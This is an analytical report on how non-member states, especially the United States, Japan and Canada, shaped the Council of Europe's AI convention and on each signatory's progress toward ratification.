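Eleven non-member states helped negotiate the convention, and five of them have signed it: the United States, Israel, Canada, Japan and Uruguay. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and the Holy See have not. None of the eleven has ratified the convention, so it does not yet bind any of them.

The eleven include most of the larger countries in the Americas but none from Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia, and China took no part. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which is based partly on interviews about the negotiations, argues that China's absence and the narrow range of like-minded governments raise questions about the treaty's legitimacy.

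The United Kingdom is a founding member of the Council of Europe and had a vote on the negotiating committee, though accounts of the talks often count it among the outsiders. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty*, for example, lists it as an observer with the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. The mistake is understandable, because the British government often sided with those four countries. The eleven non-member states had no vote, so their influence came mainly from the possibility that they would not join the treaty.

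The table shows which of the eleven have signed and how many delegates each sent, in person or online, to the CAI's last meeting and CDNET's first. The figures come from the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2025) and *List of Participants* (2026).

| State | Signed | Delegates, November 2025 | Delegates, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | No | 8 | Sent apologies |
| Australia | No | Not listed | 2 |
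| Canada | 11 February 2025 | 6 | 4 |
| Costa Rica | No | 5 | 3 |
| Holy See | No | 1 | 1 |
| Israel | 5 September 2024 | 2 | 7 |
| Japan | 11 February 2025 | 7 | 4 |
| Mexico | No | 1 | 1 |
| Peru | No | Not listed | Sent apologies |
| United States | 5 September 2024 | Sent apologies | 1 |
| Uruguay | 2 September 2025 | 5 | 2 |

Attendance does not reliably indicate a government's intentions. Argentina sent the largest delegation of the eleven in November 2025 but has not signed.

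### How the outsiders influenced the text

The Council of Europe keeps negotiating positions confidential, so the evidence for who asked for what comes from leaked documents, interviews and press reports that rely on anonymous sources. This evidence is strongest for positions on private companies.

#### Private companies

The first draft, of June 2022, covered AI activities by both public and private actors. According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the treaty to set out what democracies should and should not do with AI, partly as a tool in the US rivalry with China. But Congress had not settled on an approach to regulating AI, and the Biden administration could promise only what existing law allowed. The officials therefore pushed for a treaty limited to the public sector.

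The news outlet Euractiv obtained the wording of an American proposal from a committee meeting in Strasbourg around the start of June 2023. *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023) explains that the proposal would have limited the treaty to AI developed or used by or for governments, while letting each Party extend it to companies. Britain, Canada and Israel supported this limit, and the EU opposed it. The draft published the following month no longer regulated companies directly. The timing suggests that American pressure worked, though Stoyanova warns that the influence of any one state is hard to document.

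In January 2024, a committee meeting reached a stalemate over whether the treaty should apply to private companies, according to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a summary by the American law firm Akin Gump. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign if it did. CADE reports that the EU had proposed a text without a default exemption for companies.

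Governments also faced pressure at home over whether the treaty should bind companies. Three American technology industry groups urged the Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, not to accept binding requirements for companies, according to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*. They argued that handing regulatory authority to an unelected European body could undermine American leadership in AI. CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs* describes an open letter in which Canadian campaigners and academics asked their government to reject any exemption for the private sector.

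Article 3(1)(b) was a compromise. Under the American proposal, a government that made no declaration would have had no obligations regarding companies. Under the final text, every Party must address the risks that companies create and declare how it will do so. But a Party that chooses "other appropriate measures" may rely on voluntary ones, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. The United States did not get a full exemption for companies, but the treaty does not require Congress to regulate them.

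#### Rights and prohibitions

Japan is the only one of the eleven whose comments appear in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022), a restricted document that the civil liberties group Statewatch later published. Japan called the draft's scope "unclear and too broad" and listed sixteen provisions it considered too ambitious, including a right to human review, a right to know when one is dealing with an AI system, and bans on certain uses of AI.

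None of these survived in its original form. The final text has no right to human review. It places a looser duty on governments to see that people are notified when they interact with AI. It requires Parties to assess whether any use needs a moratorium or ban, rather than prohibiting particular uses itself. Japan therefore got much of what it wanted, although the document does not prove that Japan's comments caused the changes.

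Some Council of Europe members, as well as non-members, wanted a lighter and more flexible treaty. Switzerland asked for as much leeway as possible in designing national mechanisms, and Sweden asked whether anyone had assessed the administrative burden of the risk assessments. Türkiye, by contrast, wanted a more detailed treaty that included the provisions on risk levels and bans that an earlier committee had prepared.

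#### National security

The first draft excluded AI used for national defence. Japan asked how national defence differed from national security, which it considered a broader term. It also doubted that anyone could separate military from civilian purposes while a system was still being designed. According to Euractiv, the negotiators were discussing a wider exemption for national security by June 2023.

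The European Commission also had reasons to want this exemption, which critics often blame on Washington. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* attributes the exemptions for security and defence to the Commission's wish to align the treaty with the EU's AI Act. This is plausible because the AI Act has similar exclusions. The available evidence does not show which government proposed the final wording.

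#### The federal clause

Article 33 lets a federal state make a reservation if its constitution prevents the central government from carrying out some of the treaty's obligations. The convention must still apply to the central government, which has to encourage its states or provinces to act. The explanatory report presents the clause as a way to let as many countries as possible join, but does not identify who asked for it. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States are federations, but so are the Council members Germany and Switzerland.

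The clause could matter a great deal in the United States, where state and local governments run most police forces and schools. If the country ratified with this reservation, the convention would cover a federal agency's facial recognition system but might not fully cover a city police department's. The drafters had a precedent in the federal clause of the Budapest Convention, which the United States invoked when it ratified that treaty in 2006.

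#### Drafting behind closed doors

In January 2023, Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* highlighted a Euractiv report that the United States had asked for drafting to be limited to a closed group of potential signatories, so that their positions would not become public. According to Euractiv's anonymous sources, the committee never formally agreed to this, but its secretariat recorded the proposal in the minutes as if it had. The sources said the secretariat was under American pressure and wanted the United States to sign.

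The Council of Europe disputes that it excluded civil society. According to its explanatory report, 68 civil society and industry representatives took part as observers. But they attended the full committee, which by mid-2023 was doing little of the drafting. Euractiv reported that June that the committee expected to hold only one more full meeting before adoption, but four or five informal drafting meetings. The observers were therefore shut out while governments were settling the most disputed provisions.

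Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the committee, defended the secrecy by arguing that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public. Stoyanova points out that in the 1960s the Council of Europe had already rejected a proposal to publish its negotiating papers. The American request may explain why campaigners lost access to the drafting, but not why the negotiating papers are still secret.

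### The declarations on private companies

A Party must declare how it will deal with private companies when it signs or when it deposits its ratification. In late October 2026, shortly before Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified, the Dutch government's Treaty Database contained three such declarations:

- **Norway** will apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors. Its declaration is a single sentence with no conditions.
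- **The EU** will do the same, through its own legislation, for companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there.
- **Ukraine** will take "other appropriate measures". It also excludes territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains full control.

The EU's wording is narrower than Norway's. It might not cover a company that develops a system in the EU exclusively for customers elsewhere.

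If an employer uses AI to screen job applicants, Norway must have measures that apply the convention's principles, such as transparency and non-discrimination, to that employer. Ukraine must address the same risks, but could do so with guidance or a voluntary code. Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish the two options clearly, because the convention also gives a Party in Norway's position a lot of freedom in how it complies. The difference may show mostly when other governments follow up. They could ask Norway how it applies each principle to companies, whereas Ukraine could answer with a general account of its measures.

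The governments that pushed hardest for this choice have not yet said how they will use it. Neither the United Kingdom nor any of the five non-member signatories made a declaration when it signed. Ukraine was the first government to choose the looser option. It hopes to join the EU, and would then have to apply the AI Act. A Party can change its declaration at any time, and the drafters expected governments that chose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolved.

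### Did the concessions work?

ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve-outs* reproduces an open letter in which civil society groups asked for a treaty that covered public and private actors equally and had no blanket exemptions for security and defence. The finished draft met neither request. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly warmly welcomed the draft but, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". The EU's data protection supervisor called the text a missed opportunity.

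Defenders of the compromise reply that a strict treaty would have attracted few members. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* describes a familiar trade-off, in which human rights treaties with more rigid provisions tend to get fewer ratifications. The Council of Europe's Secretary General, quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), presented the result as a global treaty with support on several continents.

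EU member states were less committed to a strict text than the Commission's public stance suggests. Hoxtell reports that France, Germany, Spain and at least five other EU countries, along with the Commission, preferred a treaty with wide participation to a more ambitious one that few countries would join. They could accept a weaker treaty because the AI Act would bind them anyway. People in countries without such a law had the most to lose from a weaker text.

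The signatures partly support the defenders. All five governments that reportedly threatened to stay out have signed. It is hard to prove that they would have refused a stricter text, but the concession on companies probably made a difference. The other six non-member negotiators have not signed, despite the same flexible terms.

Ratifications matter most, and they give the defenders little support. No non-member state has ratified, and the EU, whose companies already faced stricter rules, was the first to ratify. The critics' account is therefore convincing on private companies but less so on national security, where Europeans had their own reasons for wanting an exemption.

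However, two years is a short time for a treaty of this kind. After signing the Budapest Convention in 2001, the United States took almost five years to ratify it, Japan more than ten and Canada more than thirteen. If the AI convention follows the same course, the defenders may yet be right, but its members would spend years without the countries they weakened it for. Those countries could still decide not to ratify, and the weaker text would be hard to strengthen.

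### The signatories in 2025 and 2026

#### United States

The Biden administration signed the convention on the day it opened for signature. In a statement quoted by Rotenberg, the State Department said that the treaty set a baseline in international law for rights-respecting government use of AI. It also stressed that the treaty closely matched existing American policy, including executive orders and rules for federal agencies. That match is now weaker because President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

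The United States has since taken little part in the committee's work. It sent apologies for the November 2025 meeting, and in April 2026 its only representative was an economic assistant from its observer office in Strasbourg, while Canada and Japan each had four delegates. This suggests that the committee is a low priority for the US government, but it does not amount to a rejection of the treaty.

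A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify the convention as a treaty. Presidents have joined some international agreements without a Senate vote when existing law was enough to carry them out. The convention's flexible wording might allow this, but a later president could reverse such a decision more easily.

Rotenberg expected the American position to strongly influence the other observer states, as it had with the Budapest Convention. The American position has not been decisive, at least for signatures. Canada, Japan and Uruguay all signed after the Biden administration left office.

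#### Canada and Israel

*The first international treaty on AI governance* (Meyer, 2024) noted in December 2024 that Canada had held a public consultation during the negotiations but had not signed. Canada signed in February 2025. In April 2026, Canada, Israel and Moldova told CDNET about their efforts to speed up ratification, adapt their domestic frameworks and develop policy tools. The Council of Europe's draft report on the meeting covers all three countries in one sentence and gives no dates, so it does not show how far any of them has got.

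Canada's constitution may slow it down. Signing a treaty does not give the federal parliament the power to legislate on provincial matters, so the government will either need the provinces' co-operation or have to use the federal clause.

Israel's delegation grew from two people in November 2025 to seven in April 2026, including the deputy director of the justice ministry's treaties department and several other government lawyers. This is a little more evidence of serious work on ratification, since a government would hardly need so many lawyers just to follow a discussion of AI policy.

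#### Japan and Uruguay

Japan has remained active since signing, and its delegates in November 2025 came from several parts of government, including the communications and foreign ministries. A defence ministry official joined online. Japan's 2025 law on AI relies largely on companies' voluntary co-operation. If Japan ratifies, the option of taking "other appropriate measures" would therefore suit it better than applying the convention's principles directly to companies.

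Uruguay is the only Latin American signatory and the most recent from outside the Council of Europe. The head of its data protection authority attended both meetings. Uruguay is a plausible early Party because in 2013 it became the first country outside Europe to join the Council's data protection convention.

#### United Kingdom

British ratification would do more to bring the convention into force than ratification by any of these five, because it would supply one of the two consents still needed from member states. Britain signed on the first day and remains involved in the follow-up. In April 2026, CDNET elected Amit Thapar, the British government's head of international AI policy, to its bureau for one year. Before ratifying, the government would normally have to lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days.

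The British government has since proposed a wider plan. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

The first three of these subjects overlap with the convention, which has provisions on human oversight, exchange of information and independent monitoring. The G20 also includes China, India and Brazil, so a compact could reach governments that cannot join the convention without an invitation. But Britain would have to negotiate a compact from the beginning, whereas it has already signed the convention and can ratify it without waiting for any other government. Ratifying it would also make it easier for Britain to ask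 the rest of the G20 to accept similar commitments.
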